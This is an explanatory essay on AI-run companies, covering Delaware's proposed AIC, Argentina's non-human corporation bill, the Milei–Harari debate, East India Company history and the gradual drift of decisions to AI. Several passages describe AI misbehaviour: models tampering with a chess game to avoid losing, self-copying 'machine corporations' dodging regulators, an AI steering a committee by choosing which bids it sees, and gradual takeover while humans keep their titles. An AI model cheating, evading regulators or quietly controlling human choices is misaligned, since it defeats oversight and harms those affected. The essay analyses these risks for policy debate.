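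Bayern's method would not work for an AIC. A company without a member would have to dissolve, and the Delaware General Assembly draft expressly prevents an operating agreement from changing this. One AIC also could not own another, so two could not be each other's member. But an ordinary Delaware LLC could be the member, and its human managers might approve whatever a second AI system told them to do. The draft requires named individuals as contacts for the state and the registered agent, but it does not require them to make the decisions.

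Zeberkiewicz's draft came out of a state committee that had studied business uses of AI for a year. Officials have a financial motive as well as a legal one, since company taxes and fees supply about a third of Delaware's budget. Nay also has an interest in the outcome, because his company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the programme's framework for industry. His co-author is Delaware's secretary of state. As of 19 November 2026, no legislator had introduced the draft. Spotlight Delaware reported in June that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. It needs a three-fifths vote in each house because it includes a new tax.

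### Argentina's non-human corporation

President Javier Milei's government sent a more ambitious bill to Argentina's Congress in May 2026 to replace the companies law in force since 1972. The bill would create a non-human corporation run by AI agents or robots. The company would not need human shareholders, and it could sign contracts and hold assets.

Even the most autonomous version of the company in Argentina's plan would need people in three roles, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). This version would record its structure on a blockchain, like a decentralized autonomous organization, whose rules are written into shared software. A human legal representative would act for it whenever the law required a person's signature, and a human promoter would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It would also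 need a human compliance officer where anti-money-laundering rules applied.

Holding one of these posts is quite different from owning the company. The representative signs but need not decide anything, like a nominal human head. The promoter has the strongest reason to be careful because of their unlimited liability, but liability "at formation" might not cover debts the company ran up years later. The compliance officer would only guard against money laundering. A director who configured or supervised an AI system would remain answerable for what it did, so the bill could leave the most responsibility with companies that kept a conventional board.

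The government then retreated from allowing companies with no human participation. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that on 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, told the Senate's General Legislation Committee that the bill would require a responsible person for every automated company. She spoke of "responsables físicos", meaning human beings, but also said that the governing body should include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company. If that wording survives, the responsible human might work for a firm that provides the same service to hundreds of automated companies.

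Experts at the hearing disagreed about AI and other parts of the bill. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that officials from two provinces, one of them the head of a provincial company registry, objected that the bill would intrude on their powers. The committee called another hearing for the following week. As of 20 August 2026, the bill was still in a Senate committee and neither chamber had passed it.

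### States that bar AI personhood

At least three American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI:

- Idaho, in 2022, provided that AI could not be granted personhood in the state.
- North Dakota, in 2023, excluded AI from its legal definition of a person.
- Utah, in 2024, forbade government bodies to grant legal personhood to AI or recognize it.

All three laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, and campaigns for the rights of rivers prompted them at least as much as worries about software did.

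Laws against recognizing AI as a legal person, such as Utah's, probably do little to stop an AI-run organization. In Bayern's company, the A-corp and the AIC, the legal person is the company, and the AI system only makes its decisions. A Utah official could accept a company's filing without recognizing the software behind it as a person. The Delaware draft might conflict more with Utah's law, because it defines "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to the company's manager. No AIC exists yet, so whether Utah would have to ignore an AIC's manager is untested.

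A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addressed the problem more directly. It would have denied AI systems personhood and also barred them from serving as company directors, officers or managers. Such a bar would block an AIC, but not a port whose human directors sign everything the AI systems send them.

### Personality without authority

Legal personality does not give a company authority over anyone. A corner shop can be a legal person, but it can't give orders to its customers. The port company can tell ships where to berth because it has a contract to run the port and captains are in the habit of obeying it. If its AI systems moved into a new AIC, that company would be a legal person but would have no authority to assign berths. Authority can also exist without recognition, as when Tinoco governed Costa Rica even though Britain did not recognize his government.

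Legal personality lets a company hire people, rent computers and apply for a bank account, although the bank will make its own checks. The company can keep money in the account from year to year. If a customer doesn't pay, the company can sue, and if it wins, the state can seize the customer's property to enforce the judgment. An AI system without a company depends on some person to pay for the computers it runs on. With a company, it could pay for them from the company's earnings, and the staff and suppliers who lived on those earnings would have a reason to keep carrying out the AI's decisions.

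## Does legal status make an AI-run organization easier or harder to control?

Registering an AI-run business as a company gives the AI system money to act with, but also gives the state a named body to sue, fine or dissolve. In June 2026 the president of Argentina and a well-known historian argued in public over which matters more.

Javier Milei announced his plan for companies run by AI agents or robots in a *Financial Times* article. He compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and hoped Buenos Aires would become for AI what Amsterdam had been for sailing ships, according to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026). Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*, replied in the same newspaper on 8 June that countries should not grant legal personhood to AI agents, and he also used the Dutch company as one of his main examples. Milei published a long answer ten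 days later.

### Money for the victims

Milei's main argument in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026) is that legal personhood allows an organization to have a net worth, so the people it harms have something to claim. If AI-run firms are riskier than human-run ones, as Harari thinks, Milei considers this a reason to grant them personhood, since he would rather have a claim on a company's assets than "no protection at all". Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make a similar case for Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company (AIC), which would give plaintiffs a definite entity to sue and require its owner to keep it supplied with capital.

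That works for software that nobody can trace to an owner. But victims usually have some protection already. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the law currently attributes whatever AI systems do to legal persons, and through them to human beings. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a bereaved passenger about fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

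If the chatbot had been a company with no money, the airline's argument might have worked. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that people could hide behind "synthetic fronts". If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. A separate company helps victims only if it has more money than they could have got from the people behind it. Milei's plan makes this less likely because he wants the owners to have limited liability, which he called "a precondition for their existence" in a passage The Nerve quoted.

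An owner could also spread a business over a large number of AI entities, with little money in each. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that these entities cost almost nothing to create, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

Suppose a business has £10 million and a 1% chance each year of causing £5 million of damage, which a yearly safety check costing £20,000 would prevent. As a single company, it would expect to lose £50,000 a year without the check, so it pays for the check. If the owner splits it into 100 companies with £100,000 each, only the company that causes the damage has to pay, and it can lose at most £100,000. The expected loss falls to £1,000 a year, so the check is no longer worth buying, and the victims of an accident would not be compensated for £4.9 million of the damage.

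A minimum capital requirement for each company, as in Delaware's draft, does little about this. Delaware would have some protection because a committee decides who may take part and could turn away an owner who kept applying.

Many of these companies would run on the same AI model. An insurer can normally cover a thousand firms because only a few have accidents in any year, and the other firms' premiums pay for them. If all thousand use a model with the same defect, they may fail in the same week. Zucca thinks the model's developer has the most influence over whether this happens but bears only a small part of the loss under current rules. He compares the developer to a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make such lenders keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca concludes that a model's developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using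 the model could not pay.

The capital rules for insurers would not solve this either. They require enough capital for a 99.5% chance of surviving the year. A defect with a one-in-500 chance of appearing in any year is too unlikely to affect the required amount, so the rule gives nobody a reason to prevent it. Zucca would instead add up the liabilities of all the companies one owner controls, make developers pay for defects in their models, and require developers to hold capital to cover those payments. He thinks limited liability could work under those rules, so he does not oppose legal status outright.

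The law professor Ann Lipton questions whether Delaware's new company would protect its owner as intended, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*. There is reason for doubt, since limited liability doesn't usually cover an owner's own negligence. An owner who chose a dangerous AI agent, or failed to stop one, might have to pay on that ground. In California, a law in force since January 2026 also prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm on its own. If the protection fails, victims gain, but owners lose much of their reason to register. (Jenkins has a more basic question, which is why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.)

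### Punishing a company that nobody can jail

Harari's central worry is that the law has no good way to deter an AI executive. In an article Ratopati translated as *AI Legal Personhood*, he argues that human chief executives want their companies to succeed but also dread spending decades in prison. An AI chief executive would have only the company to care about, and it might do anything to avoid bankruptcy if that would make its existence pointless.

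Harari adds that AI systems are good at finding loopholes. Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, found that some advanced models tampered with a chess game when they were losing to a powerful chess program. He thinks an AI-run company could exploit loopholes in a country's laws in a similar way.

Milei sees a contradiction in this. If bankruptcy is like death to an AI manager, the law can threaten it with something worse than prison, so it should be more careful than a human manager. People also cheat, and he points out that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the American energy firm Enron, which had hidden its debts, collapsed in 2001.

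Milei is probably right about healthy companies and Harari about failing ones, so their positions conflict less than Milei suggests. A manager that tries to avoid bankruptcy will avoid crimes likely to cause it. But once the company is failing, the same manager has a reason to risk a crime that might save it, as human managers sometimes do.

Both assume that an AI manager's existence depends on one company, but Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, consider companies that can copy themselves. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In their scenario, as Markovic (2026) describes it in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, thousands of "machine corporations" register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits companies governed by software. They do business in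 the United States and Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group challenges the regulator in court, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them.

Computer security specialists call this pattern a Sybil attack, in which one actor operates many fake identities. Here each identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

Milei's threat of death would do little to deter such a group, because the AI system that ran a dissolved member would go on running the others. Harari's desperate executive would also have less reason to be desperate. The state could still impose fines, but a machine corporation can break a rule whenever the expected profit is larger than the expected fine. If a breach earns £2 million and carries a 10% chance of a £10 million fine, the expected fine is £1 million and the breach is profitable. A human manager who did the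 same sum might still hesitate because of the chance of prison. The state could raise the fine to £25 million, but a company with only £1 million could not pay it.

Prosecutors would also have trouble proving guilt, which for a company often depends on what its employees intended. Evidence of an AI manager's intentions might be spread over millions or billions of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in ways that are harder for people to read. Delaware's draft would help by having courts presume that an AI agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts.

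Human owners already use shell companies for similar tricks, so the difference would mainly be speed and numbers. Delaware's draft would make copying difficult by controlling admission and forbidding one AIC to own another, but an owner who wanted copies would register elsewhere. The danger therefore depends mostly on the least careful registry whose companies other countries will deal with.

### From a company's rights to a person's

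The Next Web reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, agreed with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. His argument addresses the view that an AI system is itself a person, but not the view of Milei and Nay, who would give personhood to the company.

Hoel and Aguirre doubt that the law can keep the company and the AI system apart. They trace the distinction to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 treated a monastery as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person, whose rights differed in kind from a human being's because it had no soul. Companies have since acquired many of the rights that people have. Hoel (2026) calls this a "massive shortcut" in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, his summary of the paper, because an AI system that runs a company can use all of the company's rights, including its right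 to spend money on elections.

Hoel expects AI systems to use any rights they get to obtain more. People more readily think of a chatbot as a person than they do a company, and a chatbot can argue its own case. If AI systems won the right to vote, they could outnumber human voters by copying themselves. Hoel and Aguirre call the end of this process a "rights monster" that leaves humans with little power.

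The beginning of this argument is sound. American companies can already spend money to influence elections, and an AI manager would presumably decide how to spend it. Some people are also ready to argue for wider rights. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, names several organizations that have promoted such ideas for years, including the United Foundation for AI Rights.

The later steps are speculative. American companies have had legal personality since before the United States existed, and they have won free speech and property rights, but they still cannot vote in national elections or sit in Congress. Some states have also banned AI personhood. This suggests that legislatures can grant some rights and withhold others. One right could still lead to the next for an AI, because it could argue its own case on television, which no company has been able to do.

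Hoel also argues that granting rights inherently means losing control, because the purpose of rights is to free the holder from control. Alexander and Simon (2026) disagree in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They argue that American law, which already weighs one person's rights against another's safety, would allow a mandatory off-switch even for an AI system with the rights of a natural person. The switch would suspend the system and store its state so that someone could restart it later, whereas permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

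If they are right about natural persons, a company's lesser rights should not prevent its AI manager from being switched off. But they are discussing what the law would permit. A court might have the power to suspend the AI systems at the hypothetical port and still decline to do so because ships were waiting.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AI systems some rights would protect people. They expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that humans do not share, which would put the two in strategic competition. A system that can't own property or enforce contracts has little to gain from peaceful dealings with people and may do better by attacking first. If it had those rights, it would have property and future trade to lose by attacking. This reasoning depends on the AI system continuing to need human trading partners. If it could get everything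 it wanted from other AI systems, the rights would still make it richer, but they would give it much less reason to stay at peace with people.

### The Dutch company in Java

The States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, chartered the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charter also let it make treaties, build forts and keep soldiers. In 1619 the company captured the port of Jayakarta on Java, burned it down and built Batavia, now Jakarta, in its place. Harari reminds Milei that the company ruled its Asian empire from there in the interest of its shareholders.

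Two years later the company attacked the Banda Islands to monopolize the nutmeg trade. According to Weeks in *An AI for a CEO?*, it killed, enslaved or exiled roughly 15,000 people. Historians call the company a "company-state". Harari fears that legal personhood for AI will produce an "AI-state", a country where non-human corporations govern the people, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026).

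Milei replies that the Dutch state had delegated sovereign powers to the company, and that the state therefore "caused and allowed the abuse". An AI-run company would have no such powers. The law could hold it liable, seize its assets or dissolve it.

He is right about the charter. Weeks, a critic of his plan, also thinks that limited liability was not what made the Dutch company dangerous, since plenty of other bodies had it. She puts more weight on its sovereign power, which it held with almost no accountability. The company's agents were thousands of miles from Amsterdam and a letter took most of a year to arrive, so even directors who wanted to prevent an attack would have learned of it too late. An AI-run company might create a similar delay in oversight even in the same city as its regulator, by acting much faster than the regulator could read its records.

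### The English company in Bengal

The history of the Dutch company's English rival makes Milei's reply less convincing. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. Later charters let it keep troops and make war on non-Christian rulers, but nobody in London had given it a province to govern.

In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured it for the Company, then plotted with the nawab's bankers and one of his generals, Mir Jafar. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive's roughly 3,000 men faced an army many times as large, but most of that army, including Mir Jafar's troops, did not fight. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab. Within a few years it replaced him with his son-in-law, went to war with the son-in-law, and restored Mir Jafar.

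The Company won another battle in 1764, at Buxar, against an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, Bengal's nominal overlord. In August 1765 the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. He could neither have collected the money himself nor refused the Company. The grant recognized power that the Company had won eight years earlier. The nawab kept his title and his formal responsibility for criminal justice, but the Company chose the deputy who did the work.

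Milei could fairly answer that the British state had helped the East India Company. It had given the Company the power to make war, and a regiment of the king's soldiers fought at Plassey. But London never delegated the government of Bengal to the Company. The Company used its powers as a trading company to acquire those of a state, and the formal grant came later, from outside the British state.

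The British government first responded by asking for a share, and the Company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year from 1767. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of Bengal's population, perhaps millions of people, while the Company kept collecting revenue. In 1772 the Company ran short of cash and asked for a loan.

Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773. The Act appointed a governor-general and a council for Bengal, provided for a supreme court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. An act of 1784 placed the Company's political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the Company's territories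 and army to the Crown. Its shareholders continued to receive dividends until Parliament dissolved it in 1874.

### What the companies' history supports

Parliament could do all this because the Company was a registered body in London. Its directors were within reach of ministers, it needed Parliament to renew its charter from time to time, and it borrowed in the London market. If Clive had ruled Bengal as a private warlord, Parliament could not have taken control of Bengal by amending a charter. This supports the premise Milei shares with Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, that an organization's legal form gives the state a means of controlling it.

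It took a long time, though. The Regulating Act came 16 years after Plassey, and Company rule ended 101 years after it. Parliament mostly acted when the Company needed money or after a disaster, and for some of those years the Treasury took a share of the profits. A state that earns money from registering AI-run companies could be slow to act for the same reason. In April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban suggested that some American state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware.

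Legal status also let Britain control the Company without giving Bengal any say. The people who paid the Company's taxes could not vote for Parliament or buy out the shareholders, and in 1858 the British Crown replaced the Company as their foreign ruler. Likewise, the power to dissolve an AI-run company might lie with Argentina while the people it harmed were in Bolivia or Kenya. Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

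Harari's own example doesn't support his premise that fear of prison restrains human executives. Humans ran both companies, yet Clive kept his fortune after defending himself before the House of Commons in 1773, and the House of Lords acquitted Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, in 1795 after a seven-year impeachment trial. Lord Thurlow, who presided over part of that trial, is supposed to have complained that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. Modern executives are more likely to go to prison than Clive was, so Harari may still be right about them.

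The history of the English and Dutch companies also counts against Milei's claim that a company can never hold a monopoly of power and is always one step from irrelevance. The English company had about 200,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century, and the Dutch one lasted nearly two hundred years. However, both had charters that protected them from competition at home, and an ordinary company would not have that protection. Milei also expects AI to make it easier to start a business, leading to many small firms instead of a few giants. But if Zucca is right, a thousand small firms might all have the same owner and depend on the same developer's model.

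The timing of a grant appears to matter a good deal. Parliament could set terms for the East India Company in 1773 because the Company needed a loan. Shah Alam could set few terms in 1765. Similarly, Russia recognized the Taliban without first obtaining the reforms Western governments wanted. This is the best argument for Delaware's approach, since the state would demand capital, records and an off-switch from AI-run companies while they were still small and wanted something from it.

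Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez rely more on a different argument, that without legal status in the United States the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Some of it probably would, but the operators with the most to hide would have reason to go there anyway.

To make their case, supporters of legal status would need to show that an AI-run company's assets would cover the harm it might do, counting all companies under the same control together. They would also need evidence that a state will close such a company when many people depend on it. Delaware's trial could provide evidence about assets but hardly about closure, because small, temporary companies are easy to close.

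Opponents of legal status would need to show that AI managers break the law more than human managers who face the same fines. AI systems' cheating at chess suggests this but falls well short of proving it. Opponents would also need to explain how refusing legal status would weaken AI-run organizations that do not need a new kind of company. At the port, for example, the directors could go on signing whatever the AI systems sent them.

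Hoel and Aguirre recommend that every company have at least one identifiable human with real control over it, and this rule would apply to the port. They concede that they don't yet know how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human.

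## How can decisions pass to AI while people keep their titles?

An organization can come under AI control without forming a new company, amending its charter or dismissing anyone. The directors and managers keep their posts and go on signing documents, but they stop making the decisions.

### From advice to routine approval

Suppose the hypothetical port bought its berthing system only for advice. A planner looks at each berth the system suggests and accepts most of them because most are good.

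Suppose a port planner takes ten minutes, or about £10 in wages, to check a berth suggested by an AI system, and a bad berth costs the port £500 in delays. If 4% of the suggestions are bad and the planner spots every one, a check saves £20 on average and is worth making. If the system improves until only 1% are bad, a check saves £5 on average but still costs £10. A manager who then tells the planners to stop checking ordinary berths is doing the job properly.

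But the port knew the error rate only because planners were checking. Once they stop, it can't easily notice if the rate rises again. The £500 is also an average for ordinary mistakes, and putting a cargo of explosives next to a passenger ferry could do far more damage.

The port used to employ eight planners and now needs two. The six who leave include most of the people who could plan a day's berths by hand. The job is now to run the system, so that is what new recruits learn.

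Outsiders adjust too. A captain who disliked a berth used to phone a planner, who could change it. Now the planner promises to look into it but the berth stays the same, while a request made through the system's own form sometimes works, so captains stop phoning. By this stage the system has real authority over the berths, because its decisions take effect and the people affected treat them as binding.

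The harbour master still signs the AI's daily plan. Signing takes a minute, but refusing would require another plan by noon, which nobody can produce. The harbour master has become a nominal human head, through a change too gradual to date.

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, describes the same pattern across society in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). Each decision to delegate may make sense, but thousands or millions of them together can leave no human really deciding anything. The process can also stop partway. A port that has a serious collision will probably start checking again, if it still employs someone who knows how.

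### Do people overrule AI advice?

Experiments mostly find that people follow AI advice even when it is wrong. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School reported three such experiments in 2026, with 1,372 participants. People solved reasoning problems whose obvious answer is wrong and could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not eliminate the effect.

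Those participants were not experts and had little at stake. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. Accuracy fell to 19.8% among the least experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced when it was wrong.

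Some professionals make the opposite mistake and rely on AI too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, also in 2023, gave radiologists an AI system's estimates of how likely various diseases were. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet their average accuracy did not improve, because they gave too much weight to their own judgement. The two studies may differ partly because a single suggested answer is easier to accept than a probability. People who distrust AI may therefore delay the handover at some organizations and cause some avoidable errors.

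Officials who are free to overrule a program may rarely do so. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, blamed lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the program was objective. These reasons are better evidence than the low rate itself that the clerks had given up deciding. A program that is nearly always right should rarely be overruled, but none of these reasons has much to do with whether the program was right. The government scrapped the scheme in 2019, after a ruling by Poland's Constitutional Tribunal.

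The AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's study of how users supervise the agent found that new users let it work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching for problems.

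People who routinely approve an AI's plans can still have control. A harbour master who signs every plan unread still has a good deal of control if they can tell by mid-morning that the day is going wrong and know what to do about it. This takes skill, which people may lose by relying on the system.

A 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that doctors can lose skill fairly quickly once they start using AI. It compared 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish centres during the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI assistance. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. They were experienced and had used the AI for only a few months. The study was not a randomized trial, however, and a heavier workload might account for some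 of the drop.

MIT describes an economic model that extends this concern to whole communities. People who get very good answers from AI have less reason to learn for themselves, and their learning maintains the community's shared knowledge. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good. If the same is true inside a company, the most accurate systems would most reduce the number of people able to check them.

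### Decisive coalitions

Another way to study the shift is to ask who can settle a matter. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition, which is any group of members, is decisive if its members' agreement settles the matter whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

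They propose three measures:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups can settle which matters,
- the size of the minimal coalitions, and
- their composition, including how many of the members are human.

In a hypothetical port, a committee of five people awards dredging contracts by majority vote. Any three members can settle a contract, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three people. The port then gives some of the seats to AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement.

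| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions with only people | Mixed | With only AI | Fewest people whose votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

A majority still takes three votes, but who can form that majority changes a great deal. With two AI members, the three people can outvote the AI systems only if they all agree, while the AI systems need to persuade just one person.

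The table assumes that the AI members might disagree with each other. If three of them run on the same model and always vote the same way, the two people can never affect the result. Moon and Boudreaux identify this end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A single minimal coalition isn't always a bad sign, though, because a committee that must be unanimous also has just one, and it contains everybody.

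People can also lose their seats without AI gaining any. If the port cuts the committee from five people to three, two votes are enough to win. If it then lets the AI systems award every contract under £1 million on their own, no group of committee members can decide who gets those contracts. Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway human disenfranchisement.

In the remaining pathway, agenda control, AI affects which options people see. Suppose that all five members are human again and that there are three bids, A, B and C:

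- two members prefer A to B and B to C,
- two prefer B to C and C to A, and
- one prefers C to A and A to B.

A five-member committee is choosing among three bids. In head-to-head votes, A would beat B by three to two, B would beat C by four to one, and C would beat A by three to two. An AI system that chooses which two bids reach the committee can therefore choose the winner, even though it has no vote and the members vote as they please. To get C, for example, it leaves out B.

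A system that chooses which bids a committee sees can defeat the most popular bid by leaving it out, even if the committee's preferences are not cyclical. Boudreaux considers this kind of agenda control the most subtle pathway, telling RAND that the excluded options are "just not there anymore". Counting coalitions at the meeting would not reveal the system's influence, because any three people can still settle the vote on the bids they see. The count would have to cover all the bids that came in.

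Deference to AI is harder to measure than voting power. Even if the port's five directors always follow the AI systems' advice, the board still has ten minimal coalitions made up entirely of people. Boudreaux therefore also suggests tracking possible warning signs, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

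### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Losing control of an organization may matter mainly because the organization could then drift away from doing what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this would probably happen even if no AI system ever plotted to take power.

People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence because these systems cannot run without their work and thought. American workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and they spend much of it, so businesses make what people want to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

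AI could remove people's influence over governments and companies. A state that relied on taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and those firms could use their money to influence the government. These changes would reinforce one another until people could no longer command resources or affect what happened. The paper concludes that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a plausible plan to stop it.

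In the port example, the argument is that the board depends on workers who can refuse to cooperate. Dockers can strike, a clerk can decline to process a suspicious payment, and an accountant can go to the police. The charter doesn't mention these possibilities, but the board has to consider them as long as it needs these people. The Soviet coup plotters of 1991 likewise called off an attack once they doubted that their soldiers would obey. If AI systems do all the work, whoever or whatever gives the orders no longer has to worry that workers will refuse.

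Critics can fairly reply that being needed has often failed to protect people. The East India Company depended on Bengal's peasants, yet it kept collecting revenue from them through a famine. Norway's government, by contrast, gets a large share of its income from oil and gas, which employ few people, and still serves its citizens rather well. Norwegians had elections and courts before they had oil. On this view, people are safe if they can vote, sue and dismiss those in charge, and they could keep those powers after their labour had lost its value. They could also ask AI advisers how to stop changes they didn't like, and might get better plans than anyone has now.

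Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies with enough money can also weaken votes and courts, and that good advice does not remove the pressure to keep up with competitors. But that pressure varies. A haulage firm with thin margins may have to copy its rivals within months, while a port with a thirty-year contract and no other harbour nearby can afford to keep its planners. Governments can also require every firm to keep certain staff, so that none loses business by keeping them. The reply makes permanent disempowerment look less inevitable, but it does not rebut the claim that people would lose one of their checks on institutions.

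Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions because AI erodes expertise and cuts short decision-making. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, expects people to keep their votes and formal authority while power moves elsewhere, and estimates that the loss would become irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. Those figures come from a simulation rather than observations of real institutions, so they are weak evidence about timing.

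### What the law makes of power without appointment

Long before AI, courts dealt with people who exercised powers nobody had given them. But the courts' rules all assume that whoever holds the power is a person, and *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that current law treats AI as property.

Under the doctrine of **apparent authority**, a company may have to honour a deal made by someone it never authorized, if it led the other side to believe he had authority and they reasonably relied on that. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), Kapoor ran a property company as if he were its managing director. The board had never appointed him to that post, but it knew what he was doing and let him continue. He hired a firm of architects, and the English Court of Appeal made the company pay them. The impression of authority has to come from the company, so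 a person's own claim to have authority is not enough.

The port's directors have behaved much like Kapoor's board by letting the AI systems place orders for years, and suppliers have come to rely on those orders. The suppliers would probably get paid even without this doctrine, because electronic contracting law already treats the systems' orders as the company's own. Neither rule would help a supplier who knew the directors had forbidden the purchase, or give the AI systems any rights against the company.

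Section 251 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person whose "directions or instructions" a company's directors are accustomed to follow. The law imposes some of a director's duties on shadow directors, in order to reach people who run companies without sitting on the board. A person is not a shadow director merely because the directors act on their professional advice. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, the Court of Appeal held that other advice can count as a direction, and that the directors need not have surrendered all of their own judgement.

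This describes the port almost exactly, except that the AI systems are not a person. In British statutes "person" includes companies and other bodies, but not software. The company that supplies the systems could be a shadow director if it used them to steer the port's business. If it merely sold them and did not know what they would recommend on a given day, it probably gave the directors no instructions.

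Mukherjee and Chang suggest a way to trace responsibility to people without making the AI a legal person. A court would examine what goals an AI system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and use the findings as evidence of what its makers and users had intended or should have foreseen. At the port, this might identify someone at the supplier who had chosen a dangerous goal. If it identified nobody, the directors would still be responsible.

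The Companies Act also requires directors to exercise independent judgement, and a director who signs everything without reading it is probably breaching that duty. But the duty is owed to the company, so normally only the company, its shareholders or, after a collapse, a liquidator can bring a claim. While the port is making money, the company and its shareholders have little reason to sue.

Under the de facto officer doctrine, courts often uphold the acts of a public official whose appointment turns out to be defective, because people cannot be expected to inspect every official's papers. The US Supreme Court limited this doctrine in *Norton v Shelby County* (1886). Tennessee's legislature had created a board of commissioners to run the county, and the board issued bonds to buy railway stock. The state's highest court then ruled that the law creating the board was unconstitutional. Norton,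 who held some of the bonds, argued that the commissioners had at least been de facto officers. The Supreme Court held that nobody can be an officer, even de facto, if the office does not legally exist.

An AI system would seldom benefit from this doctrine. If an American state unlawfully created an office for one, the system's decisions would be invalid for the same reason the Shelby County bonds were. If a properly appointed official signs the decisions instead, the official's own authority supports them without the doctrine, so an AI system benefits more from an official's signature than from a title of its own.

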